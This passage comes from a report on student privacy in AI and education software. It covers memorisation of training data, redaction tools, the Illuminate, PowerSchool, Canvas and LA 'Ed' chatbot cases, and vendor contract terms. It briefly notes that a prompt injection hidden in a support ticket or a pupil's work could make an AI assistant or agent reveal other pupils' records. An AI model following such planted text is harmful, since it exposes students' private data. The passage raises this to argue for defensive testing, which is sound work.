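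Vendors can make such errors less likely by testing with several accounts at once. Keeping each school's data in a separate store, with its own encryption key, limits how far an error can spread. Pupils at the same school could still see each other's data, so the software also has to separate individual users.

### Memorised training data

A model that trains on student work may later reproduce some of it. If a district trains a model to mark essays using ten years of pupils' work, its feedback to one pupil might repeat a sentence from an older essay about another family's divorce. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, but they can also memorise unusual passages that appear only once.

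In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data for about $200. The model they used is long out of date, and OpenAI blocked the technique, but blocking one way of extracting text does not remove the text from the model.

Not training on identifiable student work is the safest choice. If a school does train a model, it can remove duplicates and names first, but these steps only make leaks less likely or less revealing. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes a stricter rule, under which the trained model should inherit the permissions of its training data. Only staff who may read all the old essays could then use the essay marker. This would protect the pupils but defeat the purpose of a marker meant for every teacher in the district.

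### Personal accounts and removing names

A teacher who pastes students' work into her personal AI account exposes it even if the assistant works as intended. The work may stay in her chat history after she leaves the school. Education products such as ChatGPT Edu do not train on student data, but some consumer versions have different policies, according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025). Giving staff an approved tool makes them less likely to use personal accounts, though some still will.

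Software could also warn people before they send private information. University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026) describes research on such alerts and notes that seemingly harmless questions can reveal a person's plans, opinions and circumstances. A teacher who gets an alert still has to decide what to remove.

Tools that remove names automatically make many mistakes with student text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that the supplier had already redacted with Microsoft Presidio, a widely used tool. Reviewers working with a language model found 201 messages that still contained personal details, including 159 names. Presidio had also removed something that was not personal information from 65% of the 4,648 messages it redacted. This is a particular problem in maths because an ordinary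 number can look like a date or an ID.

These counts suggest that the tool missed something in at most about one in eight of the messages that contained personal details, assuming the reviewers found every miss. That rate may be acceptable for a research archive with other protections, but it is too high for a teacher who relies on redaction to make a whole class's messages safe to put into a consumer account.

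Names are also hard to recognise in lessons. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) gives the example of "Riemann", which a tool should keep in "Riemann sums" but remove when it is a student's surname. Its system first uses two small models and a set of rules to flag anything that might be personal. Another model then reviews each item in context and decides whether to remove it. The institution runs all of this on its own computers, so it does not have to send names to an outside company to remove them.

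For marking, the LMS can avoid some of these errors more simply by sending each essay under a random number, without the student's name or email address, and matching the feedback to the student afterwards. The essay may still identify the student, so the school should also redact identifying details and limit how long the vendor keeps the text.

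## What have breaches of education software shown?

In the largest known thefts of student data, attackers took records from ordinary school software made by Illuminate Education, PowerSchool and Instructure, the company behind Canvas. None of these thefts involved an AI assistant, but they matter for AI because assistants search the same kinds of records and add their own logs to them. A fourth case involved the Los Angeles school district's "Ed" chatbot, an AI assistant whose vendor went bankrupt six months after the chatbot launched.

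### Illuminate Education, 2021 to 2022

Illuminate sells software that schools use to track students' grades, attendance and behaviour. In late December 2021, a hacker logged in to its cloud databases with the credentials of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The hacker had unrestricted access for 13 days, according to the law firm Roth Jackson's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* (2025). The FTC says the breach affected 10.1 million students and that the data included addresses, birth dates, student records and health information.

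The FTC alleges that a supplier told Illuminate about numerous security weaknesses almost two years before the breach. Illuminate also stored student data unencrypted until at least January 2022, and had no procedure for finding and deleting unneeded data until at least March 2022. Meanwhile, it told schools that its practices were "designed to meet or exceed private industry best practices". A district could therefore have obtained a written assurance from Illuminate without its students' data being any safer.

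The company had also promised to tell schools promptly about any breach, but it took nearly two years to tell some districts, which together had more than 380,000 students. Parents can block new loans in a child's name after a theft like this, but only if they know about it.

In November 2025, Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to three states: $3.25 million to California, $1.7 million to New York and $150,000 to Connecticut. California's share is about $7.50 for each of the roughly 434,000 Californian students whose data the hacker reached. The settlement was California's first under its student privacy law. It also requires Illuminate to check every quarter that only current employees have working accounts, which would have shut out this hacker years earlier.

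The FTC finalised its own order on June 5, 2026, without a fine. Roth Jackson calls the federal approach "light-touch" compared with the states' penalties. That is a little unfair, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the consumer protection law it used here. It can seek penalties if Illuminate breaks the order, which lasts ten years and requires an outside security assessment every two years. Illuminate must also delete data it does not need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. The FTC tightened the limits on data collection after public comments, including some from the privacy group EPIC (*FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026).

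Roth Jackson notes that neither the states nor the FTC's proposed order addressed AI models that a company might have trained on such data. There is no sign that Illuminate trained one, but if a vendor had, an order against it would need to cover the model as well as the records.

### PowerSchool, December 2024

About 18,000 school districts and individual schools use PowerSchool, mostly in North America. The fullest public account of how a hacker got into its student information system is in the Texas Attorney General's lawsuit, *Plaintiff's Original Petition*. Its claims are allegations rather than court findings, but the hacker has pleaded guilty and the company has conceded some of the facts.

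Texas says that Matthew Lane, a teenager, first got into PowerSchool's systems in September 2024 with a login stolen from one of the company's contractors. The contractor had administrative access through PowerSource, a portal that support staff use to work on schools' systems. Nobody noticed, and the login still worked three months later. Between December 19 and 23, Lane returned through a rented server in Ukraine and copied two files with 150 types of data about students and teachers, including Social Security numbers, grades, disabilities, allergies and children's bus stops.

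PowerSchool has acknowledged that it did not use multi-factor authentication, according to Smalley in *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers*. Multi-factor authentication adds a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone, and usually makes a stolen password useless. On September 10, 2024, in the same month as the first intrusion, PowerSchool published a blog post recommending it to schools.

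PowerSchool learned of the theft only when Lane demanded money on December 28. Prosecutors put the demand at about $2.85 million in bitcoin. The company told schools on January 7, and two days later it said in a webinar that it had paid a ransom and that the hackers had sent a video of the data being deleted. It did not disclose the amount. Dallas's school district passed the reassurance on to families.

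In May 2025, criminals sent ransom demands to schools in North Carolina, Oregon and Canada, with samples that matched the stolen data. PowerSchool's payment may have delayed these demands, but the deletion video could not show that no copies remained, since anyone can copy a file before filming its deletion. Some families had relaxed in January because their district told them the data no longer existed, and they lost four months in which they could have taken precautions.

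A judge sentenced Lane to four years in prison in October 2025. Texas had sued PowerSchool the month before, arguing that the company's promises about security were deceptive. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation of one law and up to $50,000 for each violation of another. It also argues that the court can set penalties under the first law without proof that any particular student suffered harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove after a data theft. Families and schools have also sued, and the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2025) sent the federal cases to one judge in Southern California. In Canada, privacy regulators also criticised school boards' oversight of the company.

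### Canvas, April and May 2026

The attackers broke into Canvas through one of the free accounts that Instructure offers to individual teachers, so they did not need a stolen password. On April 22, 2026, they sent the company a support ticket with a linked file that contained hidden code. When a customer service employee opened the ticket three days later, the code ran inside the employee's logged-in session. As with the Moodle flaw described earlier, the software had not properly cleaned text from outside before displaying it. From April 28 to 30, the attackers used the employee's privileges to download data through Canvas's APIs. Instructure gave this account in a webinar for customers, as reported by On EdTech, a newsletter about education software.

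After the breach, Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Education Department, urged institutions to use multi-factor authentication everywhere and to disable free accounts that they do not manage. The advice is good but fits the PowerSchool breach better. Multi-factor authentication does little against code that runs after the employee has logged in, and no university could have closed a stranger's free account.

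Instructure detected the intrusion on April 29 and cut off the attackers' access by the next day. It announced the incident on May 1, notified institutions on May 5 and said on May 6 that Canvas was fully operational. On May 7, the attackers used a second flaw of the same type, this time in the discussion feature, to put a ransom note on roughly 300 institutions' Canvas pages. Instructure took Canvas offline that afternoon, when many universities were holding final exams. On EdTech suggests that the company had fixed the first flaw without looking properly for similar ones. This is an outsider's inference, but Instructure's security chief did say that the second flaw let the attackers "sidestep our earlier fix".

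A criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and threatened to publish the data on May 12. The day before the deadline, Instructure announced an agreement. Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says that the attackers returned the data, supplied "shred logs" as confirmation that they had destroyed it, and promised not to extort any customers. Instructure didn't say whether it had paid a ransom, but Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, thought it probably had, according to KSL's *Hackers, company operating Canvas educational platform reach agreement following cyberattack*.

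The shred logs deserve about as much trust as PowerSchool's video. Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) warns students that the university cannot verify what Instructure was told. The promise may have held so far, since the University of Melbourne said in October that it understood the data were not in the public domain. But several months also passed before PowerSchool's data resurfaced.

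Instructure says the attackers took usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages, but not passwords, course content or submitted work. The messages took much longer to sort out than the other data. Portland State learned only in July that the attackers had its users' messages but not their account details, and Instructure did not expect to deliver the contents of the messages until late September. According to the University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026), the stolen messages went back to 2019. The university has contacted a small number of students whose messages may put them at greater risk of identity theft.

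A short legal deadline would not have solved this problem. Instructure notified institutions six days after it detected the intrusion, within even New York's seven-day limit for school contractors. A European university that reported the breach to its regulator within 72 hours of hearing from Instructure would also have been on time. But for almost five months, neither Instructure nor the university could have told a student what the attackers had read about her.

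On May 11, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked Instructure for a briefing on both intrusions. The next day, two senators from the Senate HELP Committee (2026), which handles education, asked what the terms of the agreement were and whether the attackers had taken anything it did not cover. They also asked what Instructure had fixed after September 2025, when attackers tricked their way into its Salesforce system, which companies typically use for customer records. The Education Department's student privacy office asked the company about FERPA, though FERPA does not let the office fine vendors.

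The lawsuits are at an early stage. A federal judge in Utah combined 33 of them in June, according to *Utah Federal Judge Consolidates 33 Education Data Breach Complaints* (Mealey's, 2026). The court has divided the litigation into three tracks, including one for individual users, and appointed lawyers in August to lead it, according to CSKD, one of the firms it chose.

By one measure, the damage in the UK looks limited. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates the severity of cyberattacks, placed the breach below its lowest category, which starts at losses of £10 million. The centre found that the breach affected about 160 higher education institutions, and it found no evidence that the attackers had moved from Canvas into institutions' own systems. CIR Magazine's *Canvas cyber incident prompts HE resilience warning* breaks the total down into 70 universities, 50 colleges and 40 specialist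 schools, and reports that the attackers took messages in only a few cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach*, most of the cost came from responding to the attack, not from lost teaching time.

This is good news about money and infrastructure, but it tells us much less about privacy, because the centre counts financial losses and affected organisations. If a criminal has a student's messages about an illness, the harm to that student may not appear in the centre's figures.

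### How many people did the breaches affect?

The most widely quoted figures for PowerSchool and Canvas come from the attackers.

| Breach | Better-supported figures | Attackers' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminate | 10.1 million students, according to the FTC | No comparable claim |
| PowerSchool | About 6,500 districts and schools; 881,249 people in Texas | 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers |
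| Canvas | Thousands of institutions; no confirmed total for people | 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions |

Attackers want a frightening number because it pressures the company to pay. People then repeat these numbers without naming the source. Smalley states the figure of 62.4 million students as fact, and the senators call 275 million an estimate in their letter. The House committee was more careful and attributed the number to ShinyHunters.

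The figure claimed for the Canvas breach is about nine times the platform's roughly 30 million active users. It could still be roughly right if it includes former students and people with several accounts, but at least some institutions that first counted themselves as victims turned out not to be. The University of Puget Sound (2026) told its campus in May that the breach had affected the university, and in June that Instructure had found that none of the university's data was involved. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Update on Instructure/Canvas Security Incident* reports a similar finding.

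Official counts can be too low. PowerSchool first reported 790,362 victims in Texas and raised this to 881,249 four months later. The hacker claimed 836,940 from Dallas alone. Dallas has only about 140,000 pupils today, so if the hacker's figure is accurate, most of those people must have left. Texas law also focuses on sensitive details such as Social Security numbers and medical information, so the official count may not include a pupil whose stolen data was limited to grades and a bus stop.

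### Large vendors, support accounts and old records

One contractor's login gave Lane access to the records of thousands of schools. When many schools depend on one platform, it is also harder to respond to a breach. During the Canvas breach, Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, joined a call on which one state's leaders were deciding whether to cut off Canvas for everyone, he recalls in the institute's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place*. Disconnecting would have protected data but interrupted every course that ran on the platform.

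Schools would not necessarily be safer running their own software. Few have security staff, and an attacker who wanted one school's records might find a neglected school server easier to break into than Canvas. When many schools rely on one vendor, each breach is bigger, but breaches probably aren't more common. Attackers have targeted several kinds of education companies. ShinyHunters has also breached Infinite Campus, a student information system, and the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, according to the House committee. Navigate360, which sells school safety software, and ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests, also had breaches in 2026.

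Old credentials explain how attackers got into Illuminate and PowerSchool, but not Canvas. In both the PowerSchool and Canvas breaches, attackers took over access used for customer support, which reached far more records than any single support request required. Vendors could limit support staff's access to one school at a time, for a few hours, after that school approves. This would slow support a little. These limits become more important if vendors use AI agents to answer support tickets, because a ticket could contain a prompt injection.

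All three companies also held data for longer than seems necessary. The stolen Melbourne messages covered seven years, so they could include a question from a first-year student in 2019 who had long since graduated. Times Higher Education's *Personalised phishing attacks likely after global Canvas hack* reports that the University of Auckland also feared that past users' messages were affected. Universities have to keep some records for decades, such as transcript marks, but they have much less reason to keep every message about a missed deadline.

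Deletion depends on schools as well as vendors, because vendors often keep data until the school tells them to stop. The Utah Privacy Commission's *Educational Data Collection & Breaches* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of Utah's school districts, only 30% said they had a written deletion process for educational technology. The other 70% had none or were unsure. The breach affected nearly a million students in the state.

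### "Ed", the Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, an AI assistant made by the Boston company AllHere. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho called it a "personal assistant" for students and families. It could answer questions about grades and upcoming tests in several languages, according to Education Week (2026), so it needed access to a lot of student data. The contract was worth $6 million. The district had paid $3 million when it dropped the company about three months after the launch, Fortune (2026) reports. By then AllHere had furloughed nearly all its staff, and it filed for bankruptcy that September.

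A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that the company's chatbot, Ed, put students' personal information into prompts even when the question did not require it, shared the prompts with other companies unnecessarily and processed many of them on servers abroad. Butcher and Smith (2026), in *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, treat the affair as proof that schools need help with AI. The engineer's claims are one person's account, and they concern careless handling of data, not theft. They are plausible, however, because it is easier for a developer to send the model everything about a student than to work out what each question needs.

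In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). They accuse her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million, according to LA School Report. A verdict on these charges would not establish whether the company misused student data.

The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and sources linked the search to the AllHere contract. The district placed him on paid leave, and he resigned on June 21. He had said publicly that he played no part in choosing the company. LA School Report has since described a meeting invitation that suggests district administrators were consulting people connected with AllHere five months before the vote on the contract. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

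Other schools may learn more from the collapse than from the alleged fraud. A vendor that has furloughed almost everyone who understands its systems may be unable to find a student's chat logs, let alone prove that it has deleted them. Suing a bankrupt company for breaking its promise to delete the logs would achieve little. A school is in a better position if it controls the account that holds the logs, because it can then shut off the vendor's access and delete them itself.

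### What conversation logs would add to a theft

The stolen Canvas messages are the closest thing so far to a large theft of chat logs from education software. Because people can write anything in a message, Instructure had to search the text to learn what each student had lost, which took months. It would have known at once if the attackers had stolen a table of birth dates.

A breach of an assistant's logs would probably be worse. A student may send her lecturer a few messages a term, but she could ask an assistant dozens of questions in an evening. She is also likely to be franker with the assistant, since no teacher seems to be reading. Students may mostly use personal accounts when they turn to AI for counselling or therapy, but if their institution provides a good assistant, some will use that instead.

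The logs would also contain private information about people who never used the assistant. A student might describe a friend's eating disorder, or a teacher might ask how to handle a pupil whose father has just gone to prison. To warn these people after a theft, the vendor would have to identify them from the text, often from a first name or a phrase such as "my roommate". It would probably use another language model for this, and so process the most private conversations a second time.

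Criminals could use the logs more effectively than a list of names. The Cyber Monitoring Centre thinks the Canvas breach is more likely to lead to convincing fraudulent emails than to direct extortion of students. An email that appears to come from a student's history lecturer is already fairly convincing. It would be much more convincing if it included details from the logs, such as the essay the student was struggling with and the extension she was afraid to ask for.

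Hackers can also extort victims directly when the stolen material is intimate enough. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients. A university can reset a stolen password, but it can't make a student's conversations about self-harm private again once they have been copied.

Since the breach, Melbourne has reminded students not to send confidential health information through Canvas and to use a separate, secure form to request special consideration. This works reasonably well for a medical certificate, which a student knows she is sending, but it would work less well for an assistant, because a question about a late essay can turn into a conversation about depression within three messages. The institution can protect students further by storing the assistant's logs separately from the gradebook and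 other records, under different credentials, so that someone who hijacks one support account can't reach both.

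## What should a contract with an AI vendor say?

A contract with an AI vendor turns general legal duties into specific promises, with deadlines and consequences. EU and UK law requires one. In the United States, a contract is the most obvious way for a school to show that it has the direct control over student records required by FERPA. Most schools start from a vendor's terms or a model agreement and change a few sentences, so it helps to know which ones matter.

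The newest model for vendor contracts is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Microsoft announced in September. The AFT set up the academy, which trains teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies that sign the standard also fund the body that enforces it. Districts should therefore read the terms as the result of a negotiation, though the funding does not make them weak.

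Many US districts use the National Data Privacy Agreement, a model contract from the Student Data Privacy Consortium. Once a vendor has signed it with one district and agreed to a general offer of terms, other districts in the state can adopt the same terms by signing the offer. In Europe, Article 28 of the GDPR lists what a contract between an institution and its processor must contain.

| | AFT standard | National Data Privacy Agreement (first version) | GDPR processor contract |
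|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Only to deliver the product; no training except for safety | Only for agreed services, but the vendor may develop its products with de-identified data | Only on the institution's documented instructions |
| Deletion | Within 180 days | Within 60 days of a written request | Deletion or return when the service ends; no fixed number of days |
| New subprocessors | Notice, a chance to object and a right to leave | Must protect data equally well; no right to object | Institution's authorisation, with a chance to object to changes |
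| Breach notice | 72 hours after the vendor reasonably suspects a breach | 72 hours after the vendor confirms one | Without undue delay |
| Audit | Certificates and reports, mostly for the academy | By the district, once a year or after a breach | By the institution, including inspections |

The AFT standard is the strictest on training and breach notice, but the older agreement requires vendors to delete data in a third of the time, and both alternatives give institutions better audit rights.

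### How a district gets the standard

Districts are not parties to the agreement between Microsoft and the academy, so they can enforce its terms only after adding them to their own contracts. ABC News reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the standards would apply from November 1 to all schools with Microsoft contracts. But the text he signed only obliges Microsoft to offer the protections on request. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet, likewise says that districts "can add them". A district that waited for November 1 without requesting the protections probably has no new rights.

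Few of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States seem to have asked. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber) reports that in early December a Microsoft executive put the number of interested districts at about two dozen.

Anthropic signed a binding AI safety and privacy agreement with teachers unions on November 10. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), the agreement's terms apply automatically to existing contracts with districts that use Claude for Teachers, the company's free product for school staff. This arrangement is better because it also protects districts without a lawyer. OpenAI said in September that it was discussing a similar pact, and Google had not said whether it would offer one. Microsoft and Anthropic appear to be the only signatories so far.

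Universities may also be able to use the standard, because it defines a customer as any US educational entity that licenses the products. However, in its fact sheet, Microsoft makes the offer only to school districts.

### Purpose and scope

A purpose clause should stop a vendor from collecting essays for feedback and then using them for something else. It can fail to do this if it allows the vendor to use data "to provide and improve our services", or refers to another document that the vendor can edit. The first version of the National Data Privacy Agreement allowed uses stated in the service agreement or otherwise authorised by law. Colorado terms published by Wilson Language (2026), which sells reading programmes, delete the reference to the service agreement and change "otherwise authorized" to "otherwise required". Under those terms, the vendor can go beyond the listed services only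 if the law requires it to.

The AFT standard lets a company collect only what is strictly necessary for the contracted product and bars it from using student data for product development. It covers generative AI tools that companies primarily design and market for education. Its main gap is that it excludes general office, communication and search products, even when schools license them. The National Academy for AI Instruction's copy for Anthropic contains the same exclusion. A pupil may therefore have the standard's protection when she practises reading with a Microsoft tool made for schools, but not when she asks a general-purpose Copilot for help with an essay in Word. A district should name every product it wants to cover, including the AI features in its office software.

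The contract should also be with the institution, not with individual teachers. Anthropic states in its school terms that it acts as a school official, but a teacher who clicks "accept" usually has no authority to appoint one. In July 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers with individual teacher accounts and pledged to align its data protections with FERPA. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still violate FERPA. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* describes a newer licence under which the district holds the terms and manages the accounts.

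### Training and product improvement

Vendors can word a promise not to train on an institution's data so that it still allows some training. "We do not train our foundation models on your data" allows training of smaller models. "We do not train on personal information" allows training on essays without names. "Not by default" allows training if an administrator changes a setting, even without realising what it does.

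The AFT standard closes these gaps. Its ban covers fine-tuning and benchmarking as well as training, and it applies to de-identified data and to data the company collected before signing. The company also cannot train on artificial examples generated from student work. The ban binds subprocessors and never expires.

The one exception is for safety and security. The company may process student data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming, threats of violence and hacking. It may also use the data to improve a classifier, a model that flags messages showing these dangers. It must use as little data as possible, delete data it no longer needs for that purpose, and show that any use meets these conditions.

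The exception is reasonable, because a classifier that was never trained on how 12-year-olds write about self-harm may miss it. But it lets the company keep and learn from some of the most sensitive messages pupils write. The standard also lets companies build safety functions into a broader model, which makes it hard for an outsider to check that the data improved only the safety part. A senior officer of the company must confirm this in writing every year, but only if the academy asks.

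A second gap comes from the definition of telemetry. The standard does not protect de-identified technical data about how people use a product. Companies may use this data to improve products, but not for advertising, profiling or training generative models. A company could argue that it may still train other kinds of model, such as one that predicts when pupils will give up on an exercise.

Sparks gives an example of how AI could identify a pupil by combining details. The pupil's essay mentions a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher asks for help writing to a child whose parents decided to divorce after such a trip. But the standard should protect essays, because they are not technical data. A pupil is more likely to be identified at a small school where only one pupil uses a dyslexia feature, because companies may link telemetry to a particular school for some purposes.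 A district could limit telemetry to security and reliability, and require the company to combine data from many schools before using it for anything else.

Large vendors now readily agree to a basic ban on training their models on customers' data. Anthropic's school terms bar it from training on customers' content. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT Edu conversations by default, and Google and Microsoft make similar promises for the main services in their education licences. Districts should therefore focus their negotiations on the exceptions to these promises.

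### Retention and deletion

A vendor's promise to keep data only "as long as necessary" offers little protection, because the vendor decides what is necessary. The National Academy for AI Instruction's standard instead lets the customer set retention periods and start deletion itself through administrative tools. The vendor then has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. Backups also have a 180-day limit, but the standard does not make clear whether the two periods run at the same time. If they run one after the other, a chat that a pupil deletes could remain in a backup for almost a year.

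The 180-day limit is a small concession, because Microsoft's ordinary data protection terms already provide for deletion within 180 days after a subscription ends, and Google's cloud terms have the same maximum. By contrast, Anthropic promises to delete its copies within 30 days when a district leaves, and OpenAI usually removes deleted ChatGPT Edu conversations within 30 days. A district could reasonably ask for deletion from active systems within 30 days and one overall deadline that includes backups.

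Companies may also exempt data from deletion for safety investigations and legal disputes. A contract should require them to tell the district when they do, because the standard does not clearly require it.

Some services offer "zero data retention", which means the company does not store prompts or answers after the session. This gives the strongest protection against theft, but the school must keep its own copies if it needs them for a grade appeal. Memory needs a separate clause. Under the standard, users can view, erase or switch off what a tool remembers about them, but the school gets some of its control over memory only "upon request". The simplest fix is for the contract to keep memory off until the school turns it on.

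### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can override a vendor's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence.

The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. If a teacher pasted student essays into a Plus account and then deleted the chat, OpenAI had to keep a copy. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

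OpenAI did not train on ChatGPT Team conversations by default, so a university department might have bought it for its privacy terms. The department would still have lost control over deletion, because a ban on training does not stop a court from ordering OpenAI to preserve logs.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep those it had already preserved. In November, the judge ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified consumer conversations, which did not include ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI objected and lost in January 2026.

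Another court could treat education accounts differently, so an education licence reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The AFT standard also exempts legal holds from its deletion deadlines, as any such contract must. A contract can still require the vendor to keep fewer logs and give early warning. In a student data agreement signed in December 2025, OpenAI (2025) promises to notify the customer before disclosing student data to a third party that requests it, unless the law or a lawful instruction prevents this. A school should also ask for notice when a court orders the vendor to preserve data, since that can happen months before anyone requests a copy.

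### Subprocessors and security

A vendor can keep all its own promises while a subprocessor, such as the company that runs its language model, stores every prompt. A clause like "We may share data with trusted partners" does not let a school prevent this. Under the AFT standard, companies must publish a list of subprocessors, offer advance notice of new ones and accept responsibility for what their subprocessors do wrong. If a district objects and the company cannot satisfy it, the district may cancel without a penalty. That right is less useful in the middle of a school year, when replacing a tool that teachers use daily would disrupt lessons.

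Other terms put the burden on the customer. Anthropic's general commercial addendum has the customer authorise current and future subprocessors in advance, which the GDPR permits if the customer can object to changes. The Colorado terms usefully require the vendor to report misuse or a leak at a subprocessor within 72 hours of discovering it, even if nobody has broken the agreement. The vendor therefore cannot justify a delay by saying it is still working out who was at fault.

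Security terms should avoid phrases such as "industry-standard safeguards", since Illuminate made a similar promise while storing student data unencrypted. The AFT standard is much more precise, requiring companies to use multi-factor authentication for staff who can reach student data and to remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours. These measures would have made the PowerSchool and Illuminate thefts much harder. The standard also requires companies to hire outside testers every year and fix serious flaws within 30 days.

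However, the standard does not mention prompt injection. A district could require the vendor to test whether text hidden in a pupil's work can make the assistant reveal other pupils' records, and to share the results.

### Breach notice and audits

The event that starts a breach-notification deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. The National Data Privacy Agreement gives vendors 72 hours after confirming a breach to send notice, so a slow investigation can delay the notice by weeks. Under the AFT standard, the period begins when the company becomes aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach. That rule would have required Instructure to notify institutions about the Canvas breach at least three days earlier than it did.

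A fast notice may contain little information, as the Canvas breach showed. The standard requires continuing updates but sets no deadline for telling a district which students were affected and what the attackers took. A contract could set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and make the vendor pay for notifying families.

The standard also contradicts itself about how long a company must report breaches after a contract ends. One clause requires reporting for as long as the company holds the data. Another ends the duty after two years or when the company no longer holds the data, whichever comes first. Sparks describes the duty as permanent, but a company could rely on the two-year limit, so a district should delete that limit.

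AFT says the agreement requires third-party compliance audits, ABC News reports, but it mainly requires certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For these, outside assessors examine a company's security controls and procedures. These assessors do not directly check whether the company trained a model on pupils' essays. Microsoft lacks one of the listed certificates, ISO 42001 for managing AI, and has until the end of 2027 to get it, when almost two-thirds of the agreement's two-year term will have passed.

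Most audit reports go to academics rather than school districts. The National Data Privacy Agreement and the GDPR let institutions audit a vendor, though few schools have anyone who could do so. A contract would be more useful if it let several districts exercise this right together through one hired auditor.

### New features and agents

Many vendors reserve the right to update their services at any time, so a tool that a school approves in August may do something quite different by January. The National Academy for AI Instruction's standard requires notice before a company introduces features that collect new data or act in new ways. Administrators must be able to turn these features off, but the standard does not require all of them to be off by default. Its checklist refers to "required 30-day notices", but the clause itself leaves the timing to the customer's existing licence. A district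 with one IT manager is much safer if new features stay off until she enables them, because she might miss an emailed notice.

Vendors can also change their terms. Microsoft lists changes to its online terms on both June 15 and July 1, 2026, though many were minor. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) requires both sides to agree in writing to any material change during the current order, unless the law requires the change. At renewal, however, the school automatically accepts the changes, so the school should compare the old and new terms before each renewal.

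The rules on agents are among the standard's best, but they are narrow. Districts must be able to disable agents for students. Student agents that act outside the company's own systems, for example by buying something or submitting work elsewhere, must be off until an administrator enables them. The administrator must limit these agents' permissions, and the company must keep a full log.

Microsoft's own systems include email and Teams, so the default-off rule may not cover an agent that sends a pupil's message to a classmate. The rule also does not apply to teachers' agents, which usually have access to far more data. The standard requires approval and logging for "any such capability", but it is unclear whether this covers staff. A contract should apply the same default-off rule to every agent that can read student records or send messages, whoever is using it.

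### Liability and exit

A district that adopts the AFT standard can end the contract if the company does not fix a serious breach, and can seek damages under its own agreement with the company. But any limit on damages in that agreement still applies. If the limit is a year's fees, a district that uses a free product could recover almost nothing. Districts should ask for a separate, higher limit for data breaches and misuse of student data.

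If a district or user sues the academy or the AFT over a product, the standard requires the company to defend the case and pay any damages. It doesn't require the company to do the same for districts.

Districts also can't enforce all of it. The standard states that districts may not enforce the duty to produce plain-language guides for families or the duty to fund an independent study of whether products work fairly for different groups of students. Only the academy can enforce these duties, through talks and by giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Microsoft's fact sheet still lists the guides and the study among ten "contractually enforceable protections for schools". A district that wants guides for its families should write that duty into its own contract.

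Some vendors ask customers to cover the vendor's legal costs in certain cases, which many US public bodies cannot legally do. Anthropic's addendum drops that duty where state law forbids it and applies the law of the school's state to the contract. A public school that has a legal right to cancel can also do so on 30 days' notice, but Anthropic keeps any fees paid in advance.

A school can leave a vendor more easily if it can take its data with it. The standard requires free export in common formats at any time during the contract and for at least 30 days after the contract ends. Schools should test the export before they need it, because a vendor that collapses as AllHere did may have nobody left to help.

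A company can leave the standard on 60 days' notice, so districts should copy the protections into their own contracts instead of linking to the AFT's document. Otherwise, a company's departure could create doubt about what it still owes them.

### Supporters and critics

AFT president Randi Weingarten calls the agreement "iron-clad", according to the union's September announcement. In May she had said that AI companies were slow to accept the academy's terms because they would have to change their products, Education Week reports. But the deletion limit and the exclusion of office software suggest that Microsoft kept some of its existing practices.

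Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's pause on AI, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger". She objects mainly because it does not address how AI affects children's learning and wellbeing. That is a fair criticism of how the standard was publicized, but no data contract could settle questions about learning and wellbeing.

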